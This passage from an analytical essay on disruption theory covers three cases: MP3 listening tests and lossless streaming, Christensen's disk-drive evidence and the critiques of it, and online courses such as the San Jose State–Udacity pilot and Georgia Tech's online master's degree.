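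| Listeners | Test | Highest MP3 rate they told from a CD | Share of the CD's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average listeners | Salimpoor | 96 kilobits a second | 7% |
| Musicians and sound engineers, about six years' experience | Pras and colleagues | 192 kilobits a second | 14% |
| Sound engineers, more than ten years' experience | Sutherland | 320 kilobits a second | 23% |

A sound engineer who objected to a 320-kilobit file may have heard a real fault that the average customer could not hear in ordinary listening. The engineers listened in a quiet room, through studio loudspeakers, to a few seconds of music they could repeat. Those conditions make faults easier to hear, but few people listen to music that way.

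### Did students prefer MP3?

In March 2009, Dale Dougherty's *Are iPods changing our perception of music?* reported on a panel he had been on with Jonathan Berger, a professor of music at Stanford University. Berger said that he tested his incoming students each year and that their liking for MP3 kept rising. He suggested that they liked the format's "sizzle sounds" because they were used to them. About a week later, Engadget ran the story as *Survey shows increasing preference for MP3 by youngsters, audiophiles weep* (2009).

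Berger's own account, in an email that Gizmodo printed in *iPods and Young People Have Utterly Destroyed Music*, was narrower. He wrote that he had mixed uncompressed recordings with several kinds of compressed ones, including MP3s at 128, 160 and 192 kilobits a second. He had expected students to prefer the uncompressed versions, but in the rock examples they preferred the 128-kilobit MP3. Over six years the preference for MP3 rose, especially in music with cymbal crashes and brass. He called the study informal.

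Sean Olive, a researcher at the audio manufacturer Harman International, tried to repeat the result. For *Some New Evidence That Generation Y May Prefer Accurate Sound Reproduction* (Olive, 2010), he tested 18 high-school students who were visiting the company. Each compared a CD with a 128-kilobit MP3 in 12 double-blind trials. They chose the CD in 145 of the 216 trials, or 67 percent. Only one student chose the MP3 more often, in seven of the 12 trials, which is well within chance.

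If students chose the CD whenever they heard the difference and guessed otherwise, a 67 percent preference means they heard it in only about a third of the trials. Seven of the 18 students chose consistently enough to show a clear individual preference. Olive had also made the fault as easy to hear as he could, using an older encoder, expensive loudspeakers, and excerpts he picked because compression audibly damaged them, including a recording of applause. This may be why his untrained teenagers could hear a fault at 128 kilobits when Salimpoor's average listeners could not.

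Olive later added 40 college students, and the combined group of 58 chose the CD in 70 percent of trials, according to the abstract of his 2012 paper. Those with more critical listening experience did better. Harman sells loudspeakers and headphones, so it had an interest in showing that young people care about sound, but Olive published his method and counts. He wrote that Berger had published no data and had not answered his emails.

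Olive's evidence is therefore much stronger, though it comes from a small group of students at one company's laboratory. Without Berger's numbers, nobody can tell whether the rise he reported was larger than chance would produce from one class to the next. He may still have observed something real, since he used different recordings and probably different encoders. But students who consistently prefer the MP3 must be able to hear a difference from the original, so his report is no evidence that young people could not tell the two apart.

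Berger thought that people came to like the flaws of compressed music as they got used to them. Ten years earlier, Brandenburg had predicted the opposite. He argued that listeners often need long training to notice the faults of compression, and that owning a portable player would give them that training. He expected everybody to become an expert listener in time, so he concluded that encoders should satisfy experts from the start. Testing either prediction would mean following the same listeners for years, which neither Berger nor Olive did.

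### Size, speed and price

Listeners who accepted the loss in sound quality could copy music quickly and carry a lot of it. In the mid-1990s, a home modem moved at most 28.8 kilobits a second. At that speed, a four-minute song took about 18 minutes to download as a 128-kilobit MP3, compared with more than three hours for the uncompressed CD version.

According to Fraunhofer IIS's *The mp3 History*, the first customers were radio stations, which bought a forerunner of MP3 around 1991 to send speech and music between studios over digital telephone lines. They were demanding buyers, but the lines could not carry an uncompressed signal. Fraunhofer named the format MP3 in 1995 and released the first version for personal computers as shareware.

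An Australian student bought Fraunhofer's encoding software with a stolen credit card and put it online for anyone to copy. Fraunhofer dates this to around 1996, while Hackaday's *MP3 is 25 years old* (2020) dates it to 1997. Soon people could download free programs that copied a CD onto a computer at about a tenth of the size. The first portable players followed in 1998. By 2000, a player with a 5-gigabyte disk could hold 80 hours of music, compared with about eight hours of uncompressed sound. Fraunhofer IIS recalls that people at first ridiculed its idea of a pocket player for a whole music collection.

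Many early MP3s were free illegal copies, so the format's popularity is poor evidence of how much sound quality people would give up for convenience alone. Apple's iTunes Music Store, which opened in 2003 with 200,000 tracks at 99 cents each, according to Tom's Hardware's *The U.S. patent for MP3 audio was granted on this day* (2025), is a better test. Its customers paid for compressed files when they could have bought the CD. But they could also buy one song without the rest of the album, which may have mattered more to them than sound quality or file size.

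Recording professionals were unimpressed. "You can get used to awful," the record producer Phil Ramone remarked in an article that the blog Global Groove posted in 2007. By then Apple had sold 100 million iPods. In *More Evidence that Kids (American and Japanese) Prefer Accurate Sound Reproduction*, Olive (2012) argued that young people chose their equipment for reasons such as price, convenience and portability, rather than out of bad taste, and that audio companies had failed to sell them good sound on those terms.

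### Lossless streaming

Early bit rates were low because storage and bandwidth were scarce, but both soon became cheap. Fraunhofer's first prototype player, in 1994, held about a minute of music. By 2006 an inexpensive 40-gigabyte player held 10,000 songs, and could still hold about 4,000 at 320 kilobits a second. By 2012, Olive agreed with a reader of his blog that 128-kilobit downloads were becoming rare. Newer formats also needed less data. Brandenburg estimated that AAC, the designated successor to MP3, matched its quality at about 70 percent of the bit rate.

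Streaming services went through the same change. *Apple Music vs Spotify sound quality in 2026* (Boles, 2026) reports that Spotify's paying subscribers can now listen at about 320 kilobits a second, and free listeners at up to about 160. The higher rate is above the one at which trained listeners in Pras and colleagues' study stopped preferring the CD, although the formats differ.

Lossless streaming removes the remaining gap in quality by compressing the data without discarding any, so the player recovers the original exactly. Apple added it to its standard subscription in June 2021 at no extra charge. Spotify announced a lossless option in February 2021 but did not deliver it until September 2025. In the meantime, its subscribers grew from 226 million in late 2023 (Digital Trends, *Spotify Q3 2023 earnings*, 2023) to 276 million by June 2025 (Ingham, *Learnings from Spotify's Q2 2025 earnings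 call*, 2025). Any listeners who left over sound quality were too few to stop the growth.

Spotify's subscriptions did not visibly grow faster after it added lossless audio. They grew 9 percent in the year to June 2026, to 300 million (Spotify, 2026), compared with about 12 percent in the year to September 2024, when the service did not offer lossless. Growth also depends on many other things, including prices and how many people have already joined, so these figures could hide a small effect.

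Dataconomy's *Spotify reports strong growth* (2024) described Spotify's plans for a "super premium" tier with enhanced sound and other features, which might cost $17 to $18 a month, about $5 more than the ordinary subscription. When lossless came, Spotify included it in the ordinary subscription. Apple and Amazon already included it in theirs, which made it hard to charge extra. This is what we would expect from performance oversupply, but Spotify never tested whether listeners would pay for lossless by itself.

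Prices suggest that most subscribers are not paying for sound quality. In *Tidal vs Spotify for lossless audio in 2026*, Boles (2026) reports that Spotify cost $12.99 a month in the United States in December 2026, while Tidal, which streams at much higher resolution, cost $11.99. Spotify subscribers pay a dollar more a month for less detailed files, and get its playlists, social features and support for more devices.

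Many subscribers may never hear the lossless version. They have to turn it on separately on each device, and Bluetooth cannot carry it, so wireless earbuds receive a compressed signal anyway. It also uses more mobile data, as Božović (2026) warns in *How much data does Apple Music use for lossless audio quality?*. An hour at 320 kilobits a second takes 144 megabytes, while an hour of CD sound is about 635 megabytes before lossless compression reduces it. Subscriber totals include everyone who could turn the setting on, so they don't show how many have.

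## Disk drives and the tests of disruption theory

Laser printers and MP3 files replaced better products, which is consistent with Christensen's theory, but they are a poor test of whether cheap, inferior tools usually win, because people remember them for having won. The theory came from research on hard disk drives, which store a computer's data on spinning magnetic disks. In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) recalls a friend telling him that disk-drive companies were the fruit flies of business because they lived and died so quickly. He collected the specifications of every model introduced worldwide between 1975 and 1994. He found that the leading firms had managed every difficult improvement in recording technology, one of which cost IBM and its rivals more than $100 million each, but then lost their lead to smaller drives that were easy to build.

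### From 8 inches to 3.5

Engineers named drives by the diameter of their disks. In the late 1970s mainframe computers used 14-inch drives, and several new firms sold 8-inch drives to makers of minicomputers, which were about the size of a desk. In 1980 Seagate Technology introduced a 5.25-inch drive that held 5 or 10 megabytes. Minicomputer makers wanted 40 or 60 and had no use for it, so Seagate sold it to the makers of the first desktop computers. Christensen compares typical drives of 1981:

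| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes |
| Time to reach a piece of data | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Price of the drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |
| Volume | 566 cubic inches | 150 cubic inches |

The smaller 5.25-inch drive was much worse on everything minicomputer makers cared about. But the capacity of new 5.25-inch drives then grew by about 50 percent a year, while the capacity that the median desktop buyer wanted grew by about 25 percent. The capacity wanted in minicomputers also grew by about 25 percent a year, so the 5.25-inch drive became good enough there too. At those rates, a drive that holds half of what a buyer needs catches up in just under four years.

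The 3.5-inch drive, which the Scottish firm Rodime developed in 1984, in turn displaced the 5.25-inch drive. Seagate's engineers had working 3.5-inch prototypes by early 1985, and its marketing staff showed them to existing customers such as IBM. These customers wanted 40 or 60 megabytes for their next machines. The 3.5-inch drive offered 20, at a higher cost per megabyte, and Seagate's executives cancelled the project.

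Conner Peripherals, founded by people from Seagate and another drive maker, began shipping 3.5-inch drives in 1987. It sold $113 million worth in its first year, nearly all to Compaq, which put them mainly in portable computers and in desktop machines with unusually small cases. Buyers of these machines accepted less capacity for more money per megabyte because they wanted a light, rugged drive that used little power. Seagate did not ship its own 3.5-inch drive until early 1988. Christensen estimates that 3.5-inch drives first held as much as ordinary desktop buyers wanted that same year. Ten years later, the 5.25-inch drive had almost disappeared.

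### Size or price

Desktop buyers turned the small drive down in 1985 but later switched to it. Christensen argues that buyers change what they look for once they have enough of what mattered most to them. According to Danneels (2004), in *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered*, drive makers began competing on physical size once capacity exceeded what a group of buyers required.

Adner, whose 2002 analysis of overlapping groups of buyers came up earlier, offered a simpler explanation. Once buyers have enough capacity, they compare the prices of whole drives instead of the price per megabyte. In Christensen's figures for 1981, a 10-megabyte 5.25-inch drive cost $2,000 and a 60-megabyte 8-inch drive cost $3,000. The smaller drive cost four times as much per megabyte, but a buyer who needed only 10 megabytes saved $1,000 by choosing it.

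If desktop buyers had come to value small size, they should have paid extra for it and used the space it saved. But Christensen reports that Seagate shipped many of its 3.5-inch drives with frames so that customers could mount them in computers with room for a 5.25-inch drive. As late as 1991, Seagate had sold almost none of its 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers. Customers who mounted small drives in the larger space were not paying for small size, so I expect price mattered more to them.

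Size does explain Conner's first sales. Laptop makers could not have used the larger drive at any price, so it was below their functional threshold.

A third possibility is that the newcomer eventually won on the old measure as well. Christensen notes that in the earlier contest with 14-inch drives, the makers of 8-inch drives sold so many that their cost per megabyte fell below that of the larger drives. By then a mainframe maker could prefer the smaller drive on cost alone, even if it didn't care about size and its existing drives had no more capacity than it needed.

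### Why the established firms waited

Christensen's larger claim was about why established companies were slow to adopt smaller drives. Two-thirds of the firms that made 14-inch drives never introduced an 8-inch one, and the rest did so about two years after the newcomers. By 1988 only 35 percent of the established makers of 5.25-inch drives for desktops had brought out a 3.5-inch model. The established firms had the skill to make smaller drives, since the ones they did produce performed as well as the newcomers' drives. Christensen argued that their customers held them captive. Seagate, for example, asked its best customers what they wanted and acted on their honest answer.

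The economist Mitsuru Igami tested whether established firms also delay because a new product takes sales from their old one, which economists call cannibalization. Suppose, with invented figures, that a 3.5-inch drive would earn any maker $10 million, of which $6 million would come from buyers of 5.25-inch drives. A newcomer would gain the whole $10 million, but a firm that already earns that $6 million from the larger drive would gain only $4 million, so it has less reason to hurry. But an established firm also has a reason to go first, because moving early may scare off rivals.

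To measure these forces, *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) fitted a mathematical model of the industry from 1981 to 1998 to trade records of who made which drives, at what prices and in what quantities. In the model, established firms and newcomers choose each year whether to launch the new drive, and Igami estimated the launch costs that best fit their actual choices. Igami then simulated the same period with firms ignoring one force at a time. Cannibalization could explain at least 57 percent of the gap between newcomers and established firms in launching the new drive, even though the established firms could launch it more cheaply and had strong reasons to get in first.

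This supports Christensen on the facts. In an earlier draft, Igami (2013) found that across four changes of drive size, only about half of the established firms ever switched, on average about two years late, and the others declined along with their old products. The disagreement is about why firms delayed. If cannibalization explains most of the delay, many managers who waited were protecting a profitable business for as long as it lasted, and they may have been right to.

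However, the 57 percent depends on assumptions that favour this reading. Igami assumes that every firm correctly foresaw how demand and costs would develop, so his model cannot account for managers who failed to foresee the laptop. He also treats both sizes of drive as competing for one market, desktop computers, and leaves out the portable machines where Conner started. The model therefore cannot settle Christensen's argument that a new drive need not take sales from the old one if its maker finds new customers for it. Christensen argued that firms make their fear of cannibalization self-fulfilling when they wait until the new drive invades their home market.

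### Disputes about the disk-drive record

Danneels summarises several other studies of the same industry that reached different results. McKendrick, Doner and Haggard found that only the move to 5.25-inch drives clearly fitted the pattern of newcomers winning and established firms failing. King and Tucci found that firms with more experience of earlier drives were more likely to enter new markets and less likely to leave the industry. Chesbrough found that American leaders lost their position when drive sizes changed but Japanese leaders kept theirs. He pointed to national differences in how easily engineers changed employers and start-ups raised money.

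These findings show that "great firms fail" overstates what happened, but, as Danneels points out, they do not directly refute Christensen. A firm can enter a new market, survive for decades and still lose first place, and two of the studies, King and Tucci's and Chesbrough's work on market entry, did not look at which firms led.

The historian Jill Lepore made the best-known attack on disruption theory in her *New Yorker* essay *The Disruption Machine*, where she described it as founded on "panic, anxiety, and shaky evidence" (Lepore, 2014). According to Slate (2014), in the most substantial part of the essay she reread Christensen's main cases (disk drives, mechanical excavators, department stores and steel) and found facts in each that complicated his story. Seagate, his chief example of a victim, was still in business.

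The Seagate objection is fair against anyone who claims that disruption ruined the company. It is weaker against Christensen's 1997 chapter, which describes Seagate as late to the 3.5-inch drive and absent from the laptop market, but also as selling the new drives to its existing customers.

Her other main complaint was that the argument is circular. If an established company fails, she wrote, believers say that it did not disrupt, and if it succeeds, they say that it has not failed yet. But Christensen did sometimes make testable predictions, and one about disk drives failed. In 1995 he and Joseph Bower warned that established firms were ignoring the new 1.8-inch drive just as they had ignored earlier small drives. Gary Marks, a vice president at Conner, publicly disagreed, and they replied that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". Newcomers did control 98 percent of the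 small market for 1.8-inch drives that year, and the drive's largest early use was in portable heart monitors. But it never displaced the larger sizes, and by 2015 nobody made it any more.

### What counts as disruptive

Danneels pointed out that Christensen never gave clear criteria for deciding which technologies are disruptive, which are needed before the theory can be tested. Christensen called them typically cheaper, simpler and more convenient, but digital cameras at first cost more than film cameras, and DVDs always had a better picture than videocassettes. Amazon began with ordinary book buyers, not the least demanding ones. Christensen also described the internet as disruptive to department stores but not to catalogue retailers, so whether a technology counted as disruptive could depend on which business one considered.

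Danneels proposed defining a disruptive technology more narrowly, as one that changes the measures of performance on which firms compete. This definition suits disk drives, where only a couple of measures mattered. It is harder to apply to cars, because buyers trade off speed, safety, running costs, looks and many other things.

Forecasting disruption is harder still. Christensen recommended drawing two lines on a chart, for the performance buyers want and the performance a technology can supply, and looking for the point where they cross. A historian can draw that chart easily, but a manager has to guess both lines, often for a product that hardly anyone has bought yet. The definition of disruptive innovation is also still unsettled. Konno (2026) closely studied 149 documents on the subject, listed unresolved issues, and proposed yet another definition.

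### Seventy-seven of Christensen's own cases

In 2006, in one of several replies to his critics, Christensen blamed crude measures for the lack of statistical support for his theory, and argued that careful study of individual cases would confirm it. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh later did such a study for MIT Sloan Management Review. They examined 77 cases from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its sequel, *The Innovator's Solution*, and consulted at least one expert on each, such as a historian of the industry. They promised the experts anonymity and did not mention disruption until the end of each interview.

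They asked whether each case had four features that the theory requires:

| Feature | Cases in which experts did not find it |
|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 24 (31%) |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 60 (78%) |
| Established firms were able to respond | 30 (39%) |
| Established firms floundered as a result | 29 (38%) |

Only seven of the 77 cases, or 9 percent, had all four features. The scoring favored Christensen because King and Baatartogtokh counted a feature as present when experts on a case disagreed. Christensen also chose the cases himself, so one would expect them to fit his theory better than cases picked at random.

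Most of the theory's poor result comes from the second row. With overshoot in only 17 cases, no more than 22 percent could have had all four features, whatever the experts said about the rest. The experts were asked whether products improved faster than "most customers could absorb", with the example of word processors that gained features faster than people could learn them. Performance oversupply is a weaker condition, since a buyer may be able to use extra quality and still refuse to pay much for it. King and Baatartogtokh cite hand-drawn animation, which experts thought computers had replaced because it cost too much, not because it was better than audiences wanted. A studio that drops hand drawing for that reason has decided that its advantages over computer animation are not worth the difference in price. That is close to what happened to the newsletter and the typesetter in the earlier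 invented example, and it can happen without overshoot in the experts' sense.

The 9 percent figure shows that Christensen's full story, in which capable firms improve their products beyond what customers need and then collapse, is rare even among the examples he chose to illustrate it. I would not read the figure as the share of cases in which a cheaper tool won because it was good enough.

The experts had other explanations for many of the collapses. In at least 40 percent of the cases, changes such as the spread of railways had made it more profitable to be large, and firms that could grow pushed out those that could not. In at least 30 percent, so many new firms entered that some were bound to find the best business before the few established firms did. Old commitments hurt other firms. American steelmakers, for example, had agreed to pensions and health care while trade barriers protected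 them, and could not afford these once the barriers fell. The mini-mills' cheaper steel was therefore only one of the integrated mills' troubles.

In an interview in June 2014, days after Lepore's essay appeared, Christensen complained that people had twisted the word "disruption" to justify whatever they already wanted to do. He was surely right, but that doesn't answer King and Baatartogtokh, who tested 77 cases that he and his co-author had picked themselves.

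### The cheap tools that failed

Danneels noted that all of Christensen's case studies were of disruptive technologies that succeeded. This is selection bias, in which the choice of cases determines the result.

Suppose that 50 crude, cheap tools come on the market and 10 of them beat the established product. A researcher who studies only those 10 will find that they all began as inferior products, improved quickly and surprised the experts. But the 40 that disappeared may have begun the same way, and the experts who dismissed them were right. The researcher can explain how a cheap tool wins, but can't tell a manager that the next one has a one-in-five chance of winning.

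Disruptions that were planned or predicted but did not happen are easy to find. A teaching case that Christensen co-wrote describes a start-up called SMaL, which planned a camera as thin as a credit card and hoped that the big manufacturers would think it too crude to bother with. One of them noticed, brought out a better product and drove SMaL from the market. In 2003 Christensen and Michael Raynor predicted that ultrasound would displace X-ray imaging. Instead, the older methods improved faster, and ultrasound remained limited to specialised uses such as prenatal care.

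Even in disk drives, most newcomers failed. Christensen counted 129 firms that entered the industry between 1976 and 1995, of which 109, or 84 percent, failed. The 17 firms already in the industry in 1976 did not do much worse, although all but one failed or were sold.

Danneels's remedy was to start from a full list of new technologies, including the forgotten ones, and follow them for decades. Of the researchers discussed here, Sood and Tellis (2011) came closest to this in *Demystifying Disruption*. They followed 36 technologies in seven markets and identified those that made a "lower attack", meaning that they started out worse than the existing technology on the main measure of performance.

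Established firms introduced such technologies as often as newcomers did. The technologies were not cheaper than the ones they challenged, and they rarely displaced firms. Technologies that started out worse were less likely to cause disruption, as were those introduced by newcomers. Technologies were not always displaced permanently, because rivals overtook each other more than once and often coexisted.

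Sood and Tellis's study is the strongest evidence against the general claim, but it bears less directly on the tools that matter most here. It covered platform technologies, which work on a different scientific principle from their rivals, whereas Christensen's small drives were ordinary parts in a new arrangement. A tool that is worse without being cheaper also gives most buyers no reason to choose it, so it is not surprising that few such tools won. The laser printer, by contrast, was worse than a typesetting machine but cost a fraction as much. The study weakens the belief that inferior newcomers are usually cheap, but it leaves open how often the cheap ones succeed.

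### When the technology goes and the firm stays

Much of the argument over disruption comes from confusing the success or failure of a technology with that of the firms that make it. Firms can survive after their technology loses its market, and the pioneers of a successful new technology can go bankrupt.

In the disk drive industry, the fate of a technology and the fate of its makers could differ. The 5.25-inch drive vanished, but Seagate, which had made them, survived by changing to 3.5-inch drives. Prairietek, a Colorado start-up, introduced the first 2.5-inch drive in 1989 and took nearly all of a $30 million market. By the end of 1990 Conner had 95 percent of that market, and Prairietek declared bankruptcy the following year. The 2.5-inch drive became one of the industry's two standard sizes.

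*Disruptive Timing*, a theoretical paper in *Management Science*, works out when each outcome should occur. In its model, an established firm may deliberately let a newcomer take customers with an immature technology, wait for the technology to improve, and then adopt it and share the market. Someone who saw only the first few years would conclude that the firm was being destroyed. The paper describes this kind of survival as arguably far more common than the original theory suggested. That judgement comes from the introduction and the model cannot prove it, but it agrees with what King and Baatartogtokh's experts said about 29 of the 77 cases.

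Christensen's account of disk drive technology holds up well. The main customers rejected small drives at first, but bought them once the drives had improved enough for their needs. His account of the firms needs more qualification. Many failed, but their fate also depended on the country they worked in, the profits they had to protect and what else they owned.

Linotype, which made typesetting machines, shows how much that last point can matter. Danneels cites research by Mary Tripsas showing that the company led its industry for more than a century, through three changes of technology, because each new kind of machine still needed typefaces and Linotype owned the ones printers wanted. Adobe and Apple also needed its typefaces for desktop publishing, which is supposed to have destroyed the typesetting machine business. The typesetting shops that had bought Linotype's machines owned nothing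 comparable.

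## Online courses that did not displace universities

Massive open online courses (MOOCs) did not displace universities, though many people expected them to. Selection bias keeps such cases out of histories of disruption. A MOOC is a university-style course that anyone can join online, usually for free, with recorded lectures and computer-marked exercises. MOOCs cost far less than a university place, fitted around a job, and could reach people who had no university to go to. In these respects, they looked much like Christensen's cases at an early stage.

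### What people expected in 2012

In autumn 2011 Stanford University opened several computing courses to anyone online, and more than 100,000 people signed up for one on artificial intelligence. Sebastian Thrun, who taught it with Peter Norvig, later co-founded the course provider Udacity. Two other Stanford professors, Daphne Koller and Andrew Ng, founded Coursera, and in May 2012 Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set up edX.

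Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019) recall in *The MOOC Pivot* that advocates of online courses imagined the world's best professors lecturing to places with little access to education, and expected this to disrupt higher education. Koller called Coursera's plan a "blue ocean strategy", a business term for seeking customers nobody else serves. The courses would be free, and some learners would pay for a certificate. In Christensen's terms, the plan was a new-market disruption, like Sony's pocket radio.

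### The San Jose State trial

In January 2013, San Jose State University in California began a pilot with Udacity of online courses for college credit. The university reported that the state's governor and the investor Marc Andreessen came to the launch. Udacity supplied the website and a team of online helpers, and the university's lecturers taught the courses. Each course cost $150, with no state or federal subsidy.

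*SJSU+ Augmented Online Learning Environment Pilot Project* (Firmin, Schiorring and colleagues, 2013) evaluated the first three courses. The table shows the share of students who passed with the grade the university required.

| Course | San Jose State students, online | Outside students, online | Campus classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedial maths | 30% | 16% | 34–54% (students retaking it, 2004–2009) |
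| College algebra | 50% | 17% | 76% (same term) |
| Introductory statistics | 54% | 47% | 75% (same term) |

The statistics result is the most informative, because 35 San Jose State students took that course online and the campus pass rate had not dropped below 70 percent in any of the seven terms on record. The algebra figure is based on only 16 students, and a campus class in autumn 2010 had done almost as badly, with 52 percent passing.

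The pilot's task was also hard. Every San Jose State student in the remedial course had already failed it once. The outside students included 44 from a high school in a poor area, many of whom had no computer at home.

Around nine in ten or more of the university's own students stayed to the end of each course. Those who passed differed from those who failed mostly in how much work they handed in. Of the 106 students who submitted fewer problem sets than the median, 11 passed, compared with 60 of the other 107. In Firmin and colleagues' statistical models, measures of effort predicted success better than age, sex, income or use of the online helpers did. This doesn't prove that submitting more problem sets would have helped the others pass, since students who understood the material would also have found it easier to keep submitting work.

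The interviews suggest why so many students fell behind. They had to use two websites and did not always know which one held their assignments or grades. One said that an email telling students to give 72 hours' notice for an exam arrived nine hours before the exam. At first, the high-school students studied together without a teacher in the room. One helper estimated that five people accounted for about half of all the words they exchanged with students. Only one student came to the online office hours that an instructor held all term. The statistics course enforced its weekly deadlines more strictly than the others, and the helpers thought this kept people on track. It also had the best pass rates, though that may be because it attracted stronger students.

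The lecturers thought well of the teaching material. One said that Udacity had found ways to make the courses "more inquiry-based". The lecturers had helped make the material, so they were not neutral, but no one in the evaluation blamed the failures on poor lectures.

San Jose State and Udacity suspended their online courses in July 2013 after more than half the students had failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Jose State will suspend online courses offered with Udacity* (2013). Students did better in a summer session that was already under way. The Los Angeles Times' *Pass rates up for online classes at San Jose State* (2013) reported that 67 percent passed a new psychology course and 70 percent passed a programming course. The pass rate in remedial maths rose only from 24 percent to nearly 30 percent, about 15 points below the campus class, according to the education blog e-Literate.

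Much of the improvement may have come from a change of students. eCampus News (2013) reported that high-school pupils had fallen from about half of the enrolment to 15 percent, although the spring evaluation implies a lower starting share, because only 44 of its 213 students came from the partner school. Udacity had also added hints to hard problems and hired more helpers. *SJSU MOOC Study Reveals Achievement Gains but Low Retention Rates* (Waters, 2013) noted that the proportion of students who stayed to the end fell from 83 percent to 60 percent. If the pass rates left out students who withdrew, as the spring evaluation's did, some of the gain came from weaker students leaving.

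*An Examination of the Outcomes of a Brief and Innovative Partnership*, a later journal article, compared the Udacity versions of statistics and psychology with campus classes and with a redesigned online version. The first Udacity versions did worse than both, but the redesigned online courses had pass rates similar to the campus ones, so teaching online was not itself the obstacle.

San Jose State taught the remedial course on campus only in the autumn because of budget cuts, so anyone who failed it then could not retake it there in the spring. Fourteen of the 47 students who took it online passed. That 30 percent pass rate is poor, but the university offered those students no alternative that term.

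### Who finished the free courses

San Jose State's students had paid a fee and could earn credit. Most people who joined a MOOC had done neither, and very few of them finished. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente analysed every course that Harvard and MIT ran on edX up to May 2018, with 12.67 million registrations from 5.63 million people. Just over half of those who registered never opened the course materials. The results for the last year, among people who did open them, were:

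| Learners in 2017–18 | Number | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who opened a course | 980,589 | 30,650 | 3% |
| Those who said they meant to finish | 42,005 | 6,478 | 15% |
| Those who paid for the certificate track | 46,326 | 21,321 | 46% |

The 3 percent figure is an unfair measure by itself, because somebody who watches two lectures out of curiosity and leaves may have had all they wanted. The 15 percent figure is more damaging because it covers people who had said they intended to finish. It had barely changed since 2014–15, despite years of work on course design.

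People who paid made up less than 5 percent of learners but about 70 percent of those who passed. Having money at stake may have kept some of them working, but the most motivated learners were probably also the most likely to pay, and there is no way to separate the two effects using these figures.

Most new learners did not return the following year. Among those who joined in 2012–13, 38 percent registered for another course the next year. For those who joined in 2016–17, the figure was 7 percent according to the article's text and about 10 percent according to its supplementary table. The number of new learners peaked at 1.1 million in 2015–16 and then fell by half.

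They were also mostly not the people Koller had hoped for. In 2017–18, 56 percent of enrolments came from countries in the top group of the United Nations' development index, and 3 percent from the lowest. Enrolments from the lowest group had risen from about 38,000 to 55,000 since 2013–14, but the number of certificates its learners earned had fallen from 1,075 to 298. Part of that fall is probably because certificates came to require payment. In 2013–14 the number of certificates was about the same as the number of people who passed, but by 2017–18 it was about the same as the number who had both paid and passed. Someone in a poor country could still take the course for free, but without paying would have had little to show an employer.

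### What the lectures could not replace

A university sells lectures together with deadlines, people who notice when a student stops turning up, and a degree that employers recognise. Lectures are the easiest of these to compare, and MOOCs did well on them. Professors at Harvard and MIT made the edX courses, and there is little reason to think their recorded lectures were worse than those at an ordinary college.

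For a student who needs a degree to get a job, the functional threshold includes the degree, so a free course without one falls below it, however good the lectures are. Many weaker students also need someone to keep them working. A tool can therefore match the old one on the quality that experts compare and still lack another that buyers are paying for. Enthusiasts overrated MOOCs because they judged them by the lectures, much as typesetters had underrated the LaserWriter by judging it on its letters.

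MOOCs also lacked the preference overlap that had helped the mini-mills move from one market to the next. A provider that added more and better courses for curious graduates came no closer to awarding a degree. It could serve these graduates, some of whom would otherwise have studied nothing, for years without taking a student from a university.

The parts of a university education that MOOCs leave out are also the expensive ones. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente cite research finding that advisers, tutors and fellow students give the most important support, and they suspect that teaching a wide range of students well online may cost about as much as teaching them on campus. They expected MOOCs to survive in niches, mainly for people who already had an education.

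### Georgia Tech's online degree

In spring 2014 the Georgia Institute of Technology began an online master's degree in computer science with Udacity and AT&T, which contributed about $4 million. Students were taught by video, as in a MOOC, but earned the ordinary degree, and the certificate does not mention that they studied online. *Can Online Delivery Increase Access to Education?* (Goodman, Melkers and Pallais, 2019) gives the price as about $7,000, compared with $45,000 for an out-of-state student taking the degree in person.

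Georgia Tech kept much of the supervision that MOOCs had dropped. Students watched lectures when they liked, but they had the same assignment deadlines as students on campus and took monitored exams. Each teaching assistant was responsible for about 50 students. A course cost around $300,000 to produce at first, which is affordable when the cost is spread over a large class and later classes reuse the material. By autumn 2016 the computer science department had earned back its investment.

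Georgia Tech also compared what online and campus students had learned in the same course with the same instructor. Markers graded their final exams without knowing which group each student was in, and the online students did slightly better. Goodman and colleagues caution that nobody had measured what either group knew at the start, and many of the online students were experienced professionals.

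Georgia Tech's cheap online degree and its campus degree attracted almost entirely different applicants. Online applicants were typically employed Americans and averaged 34 years old, while campus applicants were typically from abroad and averaged 24. Of nearly 18,000 applicants, fewer than 0.2 percent applied to both. This suggests that the online degree took few students from other programmes, but its students might still have gone to another university if Georgia Tech had turned them down.

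The first admissions round happened to let the economists test this. Georgia Tech wanted to keep the first class small, so an official read the applications from the highest undergraduate grades down and stopped after making about 500 offers, which put the cutoff at an average of 3.26 out of 4. Applicants did not know there would be a cutoff, so someone with 3.27 was much like someone with 3.24, except for a better chance of a place. Some applicants below the cutoff got offers for later terms. Goodman and colleagues followed applicants on both sides of the cutoff through national enrolment records until autumn 2016.

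Among applicants just below the grade cutoff, 36 percent eventually joined the online degree, 18 percent enrolled in another programme, and 51 percent enrolled in at least one programme. Just above the cutoff, about 20 percentage points more joined the online degree and no fewer enrolled elsewhere, so the share enrolled anywhere also rose by about 20 points. The best estimate is that practically all of the additional students would otherwise not have enrolled in any degree. The estimate is rough, and given its margin of error, perhaps as many as a third of them could have come from other programmes. It also covers only one intake, in one subject, near one grade.

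When the economists surveyed applicants to that first intake, 69 percent called not having to commute or relocate extremely important, compared with 53 percent for Georgia Tech's reputation and 53 percent for cost. But free MOOCs didn't require commuting either, and the same people reported spending an average of only 57 hours on them over three and a half years. The economists estimated that they spent nearly 800 hours on degree courses. They valued something in a degree that free courses lacked, but the survey doesn't show how much of that was the certificate and how much was the deadlines and marking. The San Jose State courses had also carried credit, which was not enough for students who had already failed the subject.

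By 2016 the programme was enrolling about 1,700 students a year, compared with 120 on campus. Other universities copied it. The University of Illinois priced an online business degree at about $22,000, roughly a third of the price of the campus version.

### The providers in 2026

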